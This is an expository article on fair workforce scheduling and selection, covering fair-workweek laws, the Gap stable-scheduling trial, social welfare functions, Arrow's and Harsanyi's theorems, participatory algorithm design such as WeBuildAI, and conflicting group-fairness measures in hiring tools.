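Scheduling laws offer a better test. San Francisco adopted the first US "fair workweek" law in 2015, and eight municipalities and one state have since followed, according to Schneider and Harknett (2026). Seattle's law took effect in July 2017. According to Harvard Kennedy School, it applies to retail and food-service companies with at least 500 employees worldwide, but covers restaurants only if they also have at least 40 outlets. Its requirements include two weeks' notice of schedules.

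The evaluation compared 1,942 surveys from workers in Seattle with 15,747 from workers in similar cities without such laws. The law reduced the share of workers reporting on-call shifts by 7 percentage points, and clopenings also became less common, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin report in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* that workers also became happier, slept better and had fewer money problems, but were no less likely to report psychological distress.

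The US Department of Labor's review, *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, classes the study as nonexperimental because cities weren't randomly assigned to have a law. Another event in Seattle at the time could have affected the results. Still, a comparison of changes over time is much stronger evidence than a single survey.

The lack of an effect on distress is consistent with the earlier survey. Schneider and Harknett had used its associations to estimate that ending on-call shifts would lower distress by 15 percentage points among the workers who had them. If the law freed 7% of workers from on-call shifts, average distress would fall by about one point, which a survey of this size would probably miss. But the same calculation predicts an even smaller improvement in sleep, and sleep did improve. Longer notice may explain the improvement in sleep,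 or the associations may only roughly predict a law's effects.

Such laws constrain the schedule by setting a minimum rest period, and they put a price on late changes by requiring extra pay for them, known as predictability pay. This pay is part of the wage bill, so even a program that minimises labour cost will take it into account if the software includes it. With predictability pay of $8 per change, plan 1 costs $10,320 and plan 2 costs $10,380, so the employer keeps plan 1. Workers get $320, but their hours are no more stable. At $12 per change, plan 2 becomes cheaper, and switching to it removes most of the late changes.

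### The experiment at Gap

The best evidence on what stable schedules do for a business comes from a randomised trial in 28 Gap stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas, which ran from November 2015 to August 2016. Managers in 19 of the stores agreed to try five practices:

- an app that let staff swap shifts and pick up extra ones without going through a manager
- standard start and end times for shifts
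- more consistent days and times for each person from week to week
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- extra staff at times when a store seemed to be losing sales for lack of them, which 13 of the 19 stores received.

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) found that these practices raised sales by 3.3% and reduced labour hours by 1.8%, so sales per hour worked rose by 5.1%. The first report on the trial, by Williams and colleagues, put the rise in median sales at 7%. The later figures are a better guide because they come from the published analysis and compare stores by the group the researchers assigned them to, regardless of how well managers followed the practices.

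The early report estimated that the practices brought in $2.9 million of extra revenue over 35 weeks, while the additional staff cost $31,200. Scaling the revenue down to the later sales figure gives roughly $1.4 million. Even if only a twentieth of that was profit, it would be about twice the cost of the extra staff. The comparison leaves out the time managers spent on training and rewriting rotas, and a company-wide version might also need new software.

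The trial doesn't show which practices mattered. Extra staff at busy times would probably raise sales even if everyone's hours stayed as unstable as before. But total hours fell, so the stores didn't sell more just by having more people. Experienced staff also became less likely to leave, although overall turnover didn't change. In *Study finds worker-friendly scheduling boosts bottom line* (Christie, 2022), Pendem, one of the researchers, gives two further explanations: people with stable schedules put in more effort and are more likely to turn up on time.

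The trial has other limits. Three of the 19 stores had taken part in a pretest and joined the group without randomisation. Gap had also introduced two weeks' notice and ended on-call shifts in all its US stores just before the trial, so the comparison is of little use for judging the two practices that fair-workweek laws are best known for. The scheduling software stayed the same, and managers usually overrode part or all of its rotas, which was slow because they couldn't copy a schedule from one week to the next. The trial therefore tested managers correcting a narrow program by hand, and a program with a better objective might do more.

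Schedules became only slightly more stable. In weeks with the new practices, staff started or finished at least 15 minutes before or after the published time in 41% of shifts, compared with 46% in other weeks. The chance that two of a person's shifts fell at the same time of day was at best 66%, compared with 62% in the other stores.

Managers scheduled people for about an hour less per week when the practices were in place (16.6 hours against 17.7), although about half of part-timers wanted more hours. But the 77 people who got the soft guarantee went from 21 hours a week to 26. The 1.8% fall in labour saved Gap money but reduced its staff's pay, although some of them gave up shifts by choice through the app.

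Workers can also partly repair a bad rota themselves by posting shifts on the app for colleagues to take. Colleagues picked up 72% of shifts posted at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than a day ahead. When nobody took a shift, the person who had posted it usually worked it. IKEA has since tested similar tools in the United States. *IKEA Self-Scheduling Intervention* (Schneider and Harknett, 2024) describes software that lets staff swap shifts, claim open ones, ask for cover and update their availability. The software automatically approves increases in the hours someone is available, but a manager has to approve reductions.

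Many of the schedule changes at Gap had little to do with customers. Differences in the number of shoppers explained only 30% of the variation in stores' weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which moved promotions and deliveries at the last minute. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. A store's scheduling program can't prevent such changes by penalising them, because it only reacts to decisions made elsewhere. Gap could instead charge each late change to the budget of the department that caused it.

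### Programs that count preferences

Two recent studies put workers' preferences directly into the objective. Neither tested the result in a trial.

*Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues, 2025) describes a program designed for a large asset manager, where analysts check possible errors in trading data. For each analyst, the program multiplies three scores: the chance of finishing the assigned tasks, with more weight on urgent ones; how likely the tasks are to involve real errors, since false alarms are tedious; and how much the analyst likes that type of task. It then multiplies the results for all the analysts together, which protects whoever is worst off. Two analysts who score 0.5 each give a product of 0.25, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09, even though the sum is the same.

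In a test with 65 tasks and 10 analysts, the program raised the chance of the whole team finishing everything by at least seven orders of magnitude, compared with two simulated managers. The increase is this large partly because the team's chance is the product of ten individual chances, so a fivefold rise in each multiplies it by about ten million. The simulated managers were also easy to beat. One gave each task to whoever was fastest at it until that person had too much to do, and the other gave everyone a similar number of tasks regardless of how long they took.

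The program also shared good and bad tasks more evenly. But the researchers used simulated data for privacy reasons and generated the preference scores themselves. The test therefore shows only that the program can find assignments that score well on its own measure of well-being, not that any analyst would be happier or that real managers do as badly as the simulated ones.

*Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling system for a factory that makes car parts such as doors and bonnets. The system first decides which machines make which parts and when, keeping the schedule short and deliveries on time. It then assigns workers to machines using a weighted sum of how much they like the task, how experienced they are and how well they can cope with the strain, which it estimates from wearable sensors. A fairness term rewards plans in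 which workers like their tasks to a similar degree. The system treats availability and medical clearance as constraints.

The results show the trade-offs of accommodating preferences in this setting. The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from the simplest of the study's three methods, which always makes the best immediate assignment.

| What the weights favour | Preference | Experience | Coping with strain |
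|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Preference | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Coping with strain | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| All three equally | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Switching from the experience weights to equal weights achieves most of the possible gain in preference score (0.14 out of 0.17) with less than half of the possible loss in experience (0.08 out of 0.18). A manager who assumed that preferences and experience were simply opposed would miss this option.

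Ten industry experts tried the system on 16 weeks and gave its worker assignments an average of 8.5 out of 10. Their complaints mostly concerned things the objective left out. The objective penalised late deliveries but not early ones, so the schedules finished parts too soon, and the factory would have had to pay to store them. The system also moved workers between machines in the middle of a shift, because the objective didn't penalise switching. The developers suggest adding terms or rules to fix both problems.

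The two-step design also limits the influence of workers' preferences. Because production is fixed first, their preferences can affect who works the night shift but not whether there is one. Nasuta and colleagues tried solving both steps together, but the program often failed to find a workable plan in a reasonable time.

Letting people say when they want to work can also help the employer. *Workforce Scheduling with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* studies platforms that allocate time slots to workers who choose when to be available. The paper finds that common ways of allocating slots don't let workers fully express their preferences. A policy that does, and that gives some priority to full-time workers, can keep as many people available while raising their effective earnings. This is partly because people want different hours, so giving each of them a better slot need not leave any slot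 empty. The evidence comes from theory and from simulations based on New York ride-hailing data, so it too is weaker than a trial like Gap's.

### Whether stable schedules pay for themselves

Supporters of stable scheduling often say that it benefits both employers and workers, but that depends on how the cost of instability is split between them. The table shows plans 1 and 2 again, with invented figures for what each late change costs the employer, in lost sales and staff turnover, and the worker.

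| Cost to employer | Cost to worker | Better plan for employer | Better plan counting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $5 | Plan 2 | Plan 2 |
| $4 | $12 | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| $2 | $5 | Plan 1 | Plan 1 |

In the first case, the employer loses money by choosing plan 1 and needs only better information. The Gap trial suggests that this was the situation in its stores. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company might not notice the loss because wages appear in the accounts every week, while a customer who leaves when nobody can find the right size doesn't. Gap's store managers got into trouble for exceeding their hours budget, so they had good reason to focus on wages.

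Information may not be enough even then. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reports that Gap had not committed to stable scheduling when the results came out. It also cut its notice period from two weeks to ten days at the end of the trial. Perhaps the company doubted the gains would last, or thought changing its software and head-office habits would cost too much.

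The trial also supports only a modest increase in stability, because that is all it achieved. Williams and colleagues expect a "sweet spot" beyond which more stability costs a business more than it brings in. An employer might therefore profit from cutting late changes from 40 to 10, but not from spending another $600 to eliminate the last 10. Workers would have good reason to want more stability even after it stops being profitable for the employer.

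In the second case, plan 2 is better overall but leaves the employer $180 worse off, because it costs $300 more in wages and saves only $120 in lost sales and turnover. Workers gain $360 from plan 2, so in principle they could cover the employer's loss by accepting slightly lower pay and still come out ahead, but people on the minimum wage can't legally do so, and others may not be able to afford it. The employer could instead accept lower profits or raise prices. A law could also require predictability pay. Since the employer already loses $4 on each schedule change, any amount above $6 per change would make plan 2 cheaper for it.

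The third case shows the risk of setting predictability pay too high. At $12, the employer would again choose plan 2, but would spend $300 to avoid harm worth $210 to both sides together. A legislator who wants to set the right rate therefore needs to know how much late changes harm workers, and can't learn that from a record of labour costs.

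## Weighing workers whose interests conflict

An employer who has decided what stable hours are worth still has to decide whose hours to stabilise. If three people want Saturday off and the shop can spare only one, a better forecast won't remove the conflict. A social welfare function resolves it by combining everyone's well-being under each rota into a single score, but different functions can give the highest score to different rotas, even with the same data.

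### Three rotas, three answers

Suppose three workers rate three possible rotas from 0 to 10.

| Rota | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 90 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |
| Z | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | **168** | 3 |

The sum, also called the utilitarian rule, counts a point the same whoever gets it. Moving from Z to X gives workers 1 and 2 two points each and takes two from worker 3, so X has the higher sum. The product, which the task-allocation program for analysts used, depends on percentage changes. The same move raises the first two workers' scores by 25% and 29% but cuts worker 3's by two thirds, so the product is higher for Z.

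Worst-off-first, a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, ranks rotas by their lowest score, so Y ranks higher. Y would still rank higher if X gave the first two workers 1,000 points each. When two rotas have the same lowest score, the usual version of the rule compares their second-lowest scores.

Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, use a family of functions that contains all three rules. It goes back to the economist Anthony Atkinson's work on measuring inequality. If $u_i$ is worker $i$'s well-being, the score is

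$$W_\varepsilon = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

or the sum of $\log u_i$ when $\varepsilon = 1$. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how much the planner dislikes inequality. At 0 the formula is the sum. At 1 it ranks rotas in the same order as the product, and as $\varepsilon$ grows without limit it approaches worst-off-first.

A small gain for someone at level $u$ has a weight of $u^{-\varepsilon}$. A small gain for a worker at 4 therefore counts twice as much as the same gain for a worker at 8 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and four times as much when it is 2. In the example, X ranks first if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.46, Z ranks first from there to just under 2, and Y ranks first above that. A manager can choose $\varepsilon$ by asking how much more a small gain should count for someone half as well off.

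### Comparing one person's score with another's

Now suppose worker 3 uses a scale three times as long, so that a 1 becomes a 3 and a 5 becomes a 15. The worker feels the same about each rota as before.

| Rota | Scores | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 9, 3 | 22 | 270 | 3 |
| Y | 5, 5, 15 | **25** | 375 | 5 |
| Z | 8, 7, 9 | 24 | **504** | **7** |

Y now has the highest sum instead of X, and Z replaces Y as the choice under the worst-off-first rule. Z still has the highest product, because all three products have tripled.

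When the scores come from self-ratings, one worker may use the whole scale while another, who cares just as much, never goes below 4 or above 6. A program that adds up their ratings gives the first worker more influence.

The product, unlike the sum, depends on where each worker's scale starts. If worker 3 adds three points to every rating instead of tripling them, the products become 360 for X, 200 for Y and 336 for Z, so X wins. The ranking by sum stays the same, because every total rises by three. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero for each worker, perhaps a rota so bad that they would quit. Even then, any worker can veto a rota by rating it 0, because that makes the product zero.

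The rules therefore require different kinds of comparison. The sum can be used if a point means the same for everyone, even if we can't tell who is worse off. Worst-off-first requires us to know who is worse off, but not by how much. The other rules in the family, except the product, require scores that share a unit and a zero.

An employer could rescale each person's ratings so that their worst rota scores 0 and their best scores 1. Worker 3's longer scale would then make no difference. But this treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, even if one worker needs Saturdays off to see a child and another barely minds which day they get.

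Stretching also makes the result depend on rotas nobody would choose. With the original ratings, the stretched scores add up to 2 for X, 1 for Y and 1.6 for Z, so X wins. If the workers also rate a fourth rota 0, 0 and 3, it is no better than Z for anyone, but including it changes the totals to 2.00 for X, 2.06 for Y and 2.08 for Z, so Z wins instead.

Some comparisons between people are easy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one person who finds wearing a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first didn't wear one. A scheduler can similarly give more weight to one worker's lost night's sleep than to another's slightly awkward start time. Recorded facts, such as how many requests the program has refused each worker, also help because they don't depend on how people use a rating scale, though the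 same refusal can hurt one person more than another.

Another approach is to design contracts so that no worker would rather have a colleague's tasks and pay than their own. Castiglioni, Chen and Li (2025) study such contracts in *Algorithmic Fair Contracts*. Each worker judges both deals by their own costs and chances of success, so nobody has to compare one person's well-being with another's. Equal pay doesn't guarantee that nobody prefers a colleague's deal, since a long or risky delivery may be much less attractive than a short one for the same pay.

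In one model, contracts that leave no worker envying another exist under mild conditions, but they can cost the employer almost all its revenue, even with only two workers and one task. A looser rule allows a worker to envy a colleague if the envy would disappear were the colleague given one task fewer. Under this rule, the employer can always keep at least $1/n^2$ of the revenue with $n$ workers, which is a quarter with two workers and a hundredth with ten. These are worst cases, so the usual loss could be far smaller.

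### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

An employer who distrusts ratings could ask for rankings instead. Workers 1 and 2 would rank X first, Z second and Y last, and worker 3 would reverse that order. Rankings remove differences in scale, but they also remove any information about how much worker 3 dislikes X. The best-known result about rules for combining rankings is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that the options ranked can be states of a society, such as distributions of income and labour, as well as candidates in an election.

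Arrow considered rules that turn each person's ranking into a ranking for the group, and set these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
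- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

With at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule can meet all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can fail the second. If one worker ranks the rotas X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

The theorem rules out only procedures that use nothing but rankings and must work in every case, so it leaves open the possibility of fair compromise. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid the theorem's result is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. The sum, the product and worst-off-first all do this. Ratings alone are not enough, because stretching the scores discarded every comparison between workers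 and still broke the independence condition.

Another way out is to drop one of the conditions. Lehtinen points out in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that the theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy if one of its conditions is unacceptable as a norm. Independence is the obvious candidate, since how people rank a third option can hint at how strongly they prefer one of the first two to the other. An employer may also not need a rule that works for every possible combination of preferences. If staff are voting only on when a shop should open, and each person likes a time less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting never produces a cycle.

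John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 points towards a particular rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out its conditions. Each person must have preferences about risky outcomes that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function $U_i$ can represent them. The planner's preferences must satisfy the same axioms, and everyone must agree on the probabilities. If everyone prefers one option to another, the planner must too. The planner's utility must then be

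$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x),$$

with weights that don't depend on the option $x$.

Other rules fail here because they can overrule a choice that every worker prefers. Suppose two workers can either have 5 points each or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 1. The coin toss gives each of them 5.5 points on average, so both prefer it. But a planner who maximises the expected product of their points would refuse it, because 10 × 1 is less than 5 × 5.

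Someone who prefers the product could reply that the worker who loses the toss will be very badly off, and that the planner should care about this even if both workers agreed to the toss. This rejects one of Harsanyi's conditions, which is reasonable. The theorem shows only what follows from the conditions, not that a planner must accept them.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If worker 3 triples all their preference scores, the planner can divide that worker's weight by three and get the same ranking, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either version. Harsanyi separately argued for equal weights by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being any of the people affected. A weighted sum can favour spreading good shifts around, as long as people value a first free Saturday more than a fourth.

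Because rotas repeat, an employer can often avoid choosing between a high total and a fair share. If the three workers have similar tastes and take turns in each position of rota X, each averages about 6.7 points, more than the 5 they get from Y. The employer could therefore apply worst-off-first to each person's year instead of each week, with a limit on how bad any one week can be.

### Publishing the trade-off curve

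When people disagree about $\varepsilon$, an employer or agency can calculate the result for many values and show them the trade-off at each one. Körtner and Bach did this for 62,475 people in German-speaking Switzerland who registered as unemployed in 2003. They used machine learning to predict how many months each person would work after a computer course, a language course, vocational training, job-search assistance or no programme. An optimiser then reassigned everyone without adding places to any programme.

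The table shows the estimated gain in months of employment compared with no programme. The quarters group people by how long they would have worked without help.

| $\varepsilon$ | Worst-off quarter | Second | Third | Best-off quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 increases the gain of the worst-off quarter by 30% and lowers the average gain by about 6%. It changes the programme of 6% of all jobseekers and 14% of the worst-off quarter.

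When $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the other three quarters together lose about 1.2 months of work for every month the worst-off quarter gains. When it rises from 0.5 to 1, they lose about 1.7. Officials who would struggle to choose a value of $\varepsilon$ may find it easier to decide whether an extra month of work for someone with poor prospects is worth the loss of 1.7 months for people with better ones.

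Helping the worst-off lowered the average gain only slightly because some programmes worked best for them. Vocational training added an estimated 6.4 months of employment in the worst-off quarter but slightly reduced it in the best-off quarter. In simulations with a single invented programme, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 lowered the average gain by 2% when the worst-off benefited most from it, 11% when benefits were unrelated to people's prospects, and 23% when the better-off benefited most. An agency therefore can't use the Swiss curve and needs to estimate its own. Körtner and Bach note that an algorithm can redirect the gains from existing programmes but can't make a bad programme work.

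The function didn't use citizenship, but as $\varepsilon$ rose, the gain for foreigners whose native language was not German, French or Italian grew from 1.09 months to 1.47, while everyone else's fell from 0.84 to 0.64. An agency that wanted equal gains for both groups would see the wider gap as a setback, although the extra help went to people with worse prospects.

All these gains are estimates, and nobody has put the assignments into practice. The researchers used the same predictions to choose programmes and to estimate the benefits. If the model overestimates how much a course would help someone, that person is more likely to be assigned to it, and the error also inflates the estimated benefit. The shift towards the worst-off is probably more reliable than the exact number of months.

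### Voting on the weights

Someone still has to choose among the options on the curve. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a system for sharing out a public budget in which citizens choose some of the algorithm's settings. Before the algorithm runs, they vote online on how much of the budget should follow individual votes and how much should depend on projects' effects in various fields. They also vote on the weight of each field.

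Staff could vote in the same way on the price of a late change. The employer should use the median answer instead of the average. Someone who thinks the price should be $10 could pull the average up by writing $1,000, but this would affect the median no more than any other figure above it.

A majority may still choose weights that suit itself. If most staff never work nights, they may put little value on rest after a night shift. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a similar problem when people judge whether text is harmful, as most raters may not notice a form of discrimination that doesn't affect them. They suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. For instance, night workers could set the weight on rest after nights, while everyone voted on the budget for it.

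### Letting models vote for people

Voting on every decision would take too long, so Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built a model of each participant and used it to cast that person's votes. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the neediest places could mean longer drives, so the interests of recipients and volunteers seemed to conflict.

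The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations. Each answered 40–50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. A program fitted weights to their answers, and participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished the study, ten said the fitted model represented them better and five said their own rule did.

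On 50 new questions, the fitted models predicted 83% of people's choices on average and the handwritten rules 78%, though accuracy for individual fitted models ranged from 56% to 94%. One participant preferred his own rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his choices and the fitted model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow principles instead of case-by-case reactions. A staff member found that her written rule favoured poverty and income, while her answers to the paired questions favoured travel time. She chose the model based on her answers, but the difference suggests that what people tell an employer about their values can depend on how they are asked.

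For each donation, every model ranks all possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives more points for higher ranks. With three options, first place earns two points, second earns one and last earns none. If one model ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, then *b* wins with three points, *a* has two and *c* has one.

The Borda rule breaks Arrow's independence condition. Without *c*, the first voter prefers *a* and the second prefers *b*, so the two options tie. Adding *c*, which nobody ranked first, makes *b* win. This may be acceptable, since the second voter ranked *a* below even *c* and so may dislike *a* more than the first voter dislikes *b*. But whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that training a language model on many people's comparisons, the usual method, amounts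 to using the same rule.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and all but one thought the groups should have unequal influence. Their average proposal gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members shared the 46%, so each had about five times the vote of someone from a recipient organisation. Participants trusted the staff's knowledge of the whole operation, but in a workplace the same reasoning could give managers nearly half the votes on everyone else's hours.

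The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of donations, compared with about 5% under the staff's choices. The system also sent food to poorer areas and shortened the typical trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The expected conflict between need and distance did not occur, probably because staff had been choosing recipients who came easily to mind. Similarly, an employer whose rotas are far from the best possible may be able to help some workers without hurting others. The test left out some practical obstacles, such as recipients turning food down, so the gains in real use could be smaller.

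Seeing one another's models also corrected some assumptions. Staff had expected volunteers to care mostly about travel time, but many gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. Most participants wanted a person to make the final choice, so the system shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients and how each group ranked them.

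The people who ate the food did not take part. The researchers also chose which facts the models could use, although they based the list on earlier interviews. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which criticises this project among others, argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Shop staff who can vote only on how to share out late changes have no way to object to head office causing them.

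*WeBuildAI* also argues that participants would have little to gain by misrepresenting their views, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. This argument is weaker for rotas, since each worker's model would vote every week on that worker's own shifts. The method seems better suited to setting general rules, such as how to rank competing requests for leave, than to dividing shifts among the voters.

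### Values that are not preferences

All these methods start from preferences or scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a score leaves out the reasons. Suppose two workers each give 8 points to having Friday evening off, one to attend prayers and the other to play football, and a third gives 8 points to never sharing a shift with foreign colleagues. A program that adds up preferences gives all three the same weight.

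Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would make it the better choice, but the person may still have no preference. A single score for each option can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

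They propose instead that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. Its designers must be able to justify those standards to everyone on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Staff and managers might agree that religious observance comes before hobbies, and that the program should ignore wishes about colleagues' nationality. They wouldn't have to agree on how good every possible rota is, which makes a deal easier to reach.

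If workers still can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could follow standards people would hypothetically accept, or that each group could run its own system where this does little harm to others. Neither idea helps much with a rota, because an employer who decides what staff would have accepted may well favour the employer's own preferences, and colleagues who cover the same shifts can't each have a separate rota.

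Rosenfeld and Xu's case for welfare economics can be used to answer this objection, though they did not write it for that purpose. When a resource is scarce, any way of allocating it favours some people over others, so a planner has to decide how much each person's gain counts, even if everyone's counts equally. Choosing these weights openly also lets a planner give priority to people on low incomes or guarantee everyone a minimum. If the shop can spare only one person on Saturday, declining to compare the workers' claims leaves the decision to whatever rule the software already follows.

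This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid trade-offs, but it doesn't show that preferences are the right things to weigh against each other. A welfare function can use another measure, such as months of employment in the Swiss study, though the planner then has to explain why that measure matters. The two sides also disagree less about rotas than about larger questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow choices in which people willingly trade one value for another, such as planning a trip, and the choice between an early and a late shift is usually of this kind. Negotiated standards could settle which wishes count and what the program may never trade away, and a welfare function could then be used to rank the remaining rotas.

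## Fairness between groups in selecting applicants

A rejected applicant usually gets no later turn, unlike colleagues who take turns working unpopular shifts. Employers also seldom know how much each applicant would gain from the job, so they can't easily apply a social welfare function. Laws and audits of hiring tools mostly concern group fairness instead, which means that a tool's selection rates or error rates should be similar across groups defined by traits such as sex or ethnicity. A tool that is fair by one definition of group fairness can be unfair by another.

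### Three measures

The most common measures are:

- equal selection rates: the tool selects the same share of applicants from each group
- equal error rates: it rejects the same share of qualified applicants in each group and selects the same share of unqualified ones
- equal accuracy among those selected: the same share of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) formally defines all three. The paper is about tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but the same mathematics applies to hiring.

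Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and a tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 14 |
| Total selected | 50 | 38 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The error rates are equal because qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unqualified applicants. But group B's selection rate is 0.76 times group A's. More than a third of the people selected from B are unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from A.

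Qualified applicants have most reason to care about error rates, which determine their chances of selection. Unequal accuracy among those selected can also do harm, because a manager who notices that people selected from group B do worse on average may start to discount them. Equal selection rates appeal to people who distrust the records of who is qualified, because calculating selection rates doesn't require those records.

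US regulators have mostly looked at selection rates. In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. Under these guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The example falls just short of four-fifths, and selecting two more people from group B would bring the ratio to 0.80.

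The guideline is a rule of thumb. Smaller gaps can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap at least as large as 50 selected against 38 would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so a regulator might not act on it. With 1,000 in each group, the same ratio would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

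### Why no tool can satisfy every measure

Let $p$ be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, $m$ the share of qualified applicants the tool misses, and $a$ the share of selected people who are qualified. The tool then selects $p(1-m)$ of the group correctly, and for each correct selection it makes $(1-a)/a$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong selections by the unqualified share, $1-p$, gives the share of unqualified applicants it selects:

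$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-a}{a} \cdot (1-m).$$

If the tool misses 20% of qualified people in both groups and 80% of those it selects from each are qualified, then $f$, the share of unqualified people it selects, is 20% in group A but about 9% in group B. For 80% of those selected from B to be qualified, the tool would have to select only 6 unqualified people from B instead of 14. It would then select 30 people from B, and the selection ratio would fall to 0.60. To achieve this, the employer would need a tool that recognised unqualified people in B better than those in A. Selecting fewer people from B at random wouldn't work, because the share of those selected who are qualified would stay the same.

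Chouldechova uses this equation to show that when groups differ in $p$, a tool that is equally accurate among those selected can't also have equal error rates, unless it makes no wrong selections. The result explains a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its high-risk labels were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, and with that difference equally accurate labels had to have unequal error rates.

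Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar theorem for tools that give each person a probability. Applied to hiring, it has three conditions:

- Of the people in each group who get a score of 70%, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
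- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if both groups contain the same share of qualified people or its predictions are perfect. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so having recruiters score applicants instead wouldn't remove the conflict.

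Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when the groups have different shares of qualified applicants. If error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the difference in those shares multiplied by the difference between the tool's selection rates for qualified and unqualified people. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. A better tool that selected 95% of qualified people and 5% of unqualified people would widen the gap to 18 points and lower the ratio to 0.64. An employer that improves its tool could therefore fall further below the four-fifths guideline.

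A designer can still compromise between the measures. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) describes a method, FAIM, that adjusts scores to a point between competing fairness criteria, but someone has to choose that point.

### Whether the records of who is qualified are fair

The example assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. In practice, the employer only has a target variable, such as managers' ratings. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews and then checks it with standard fairness measures. If the reviews are biased, the measures will be biased too, and the model can seem fair when it isn't.

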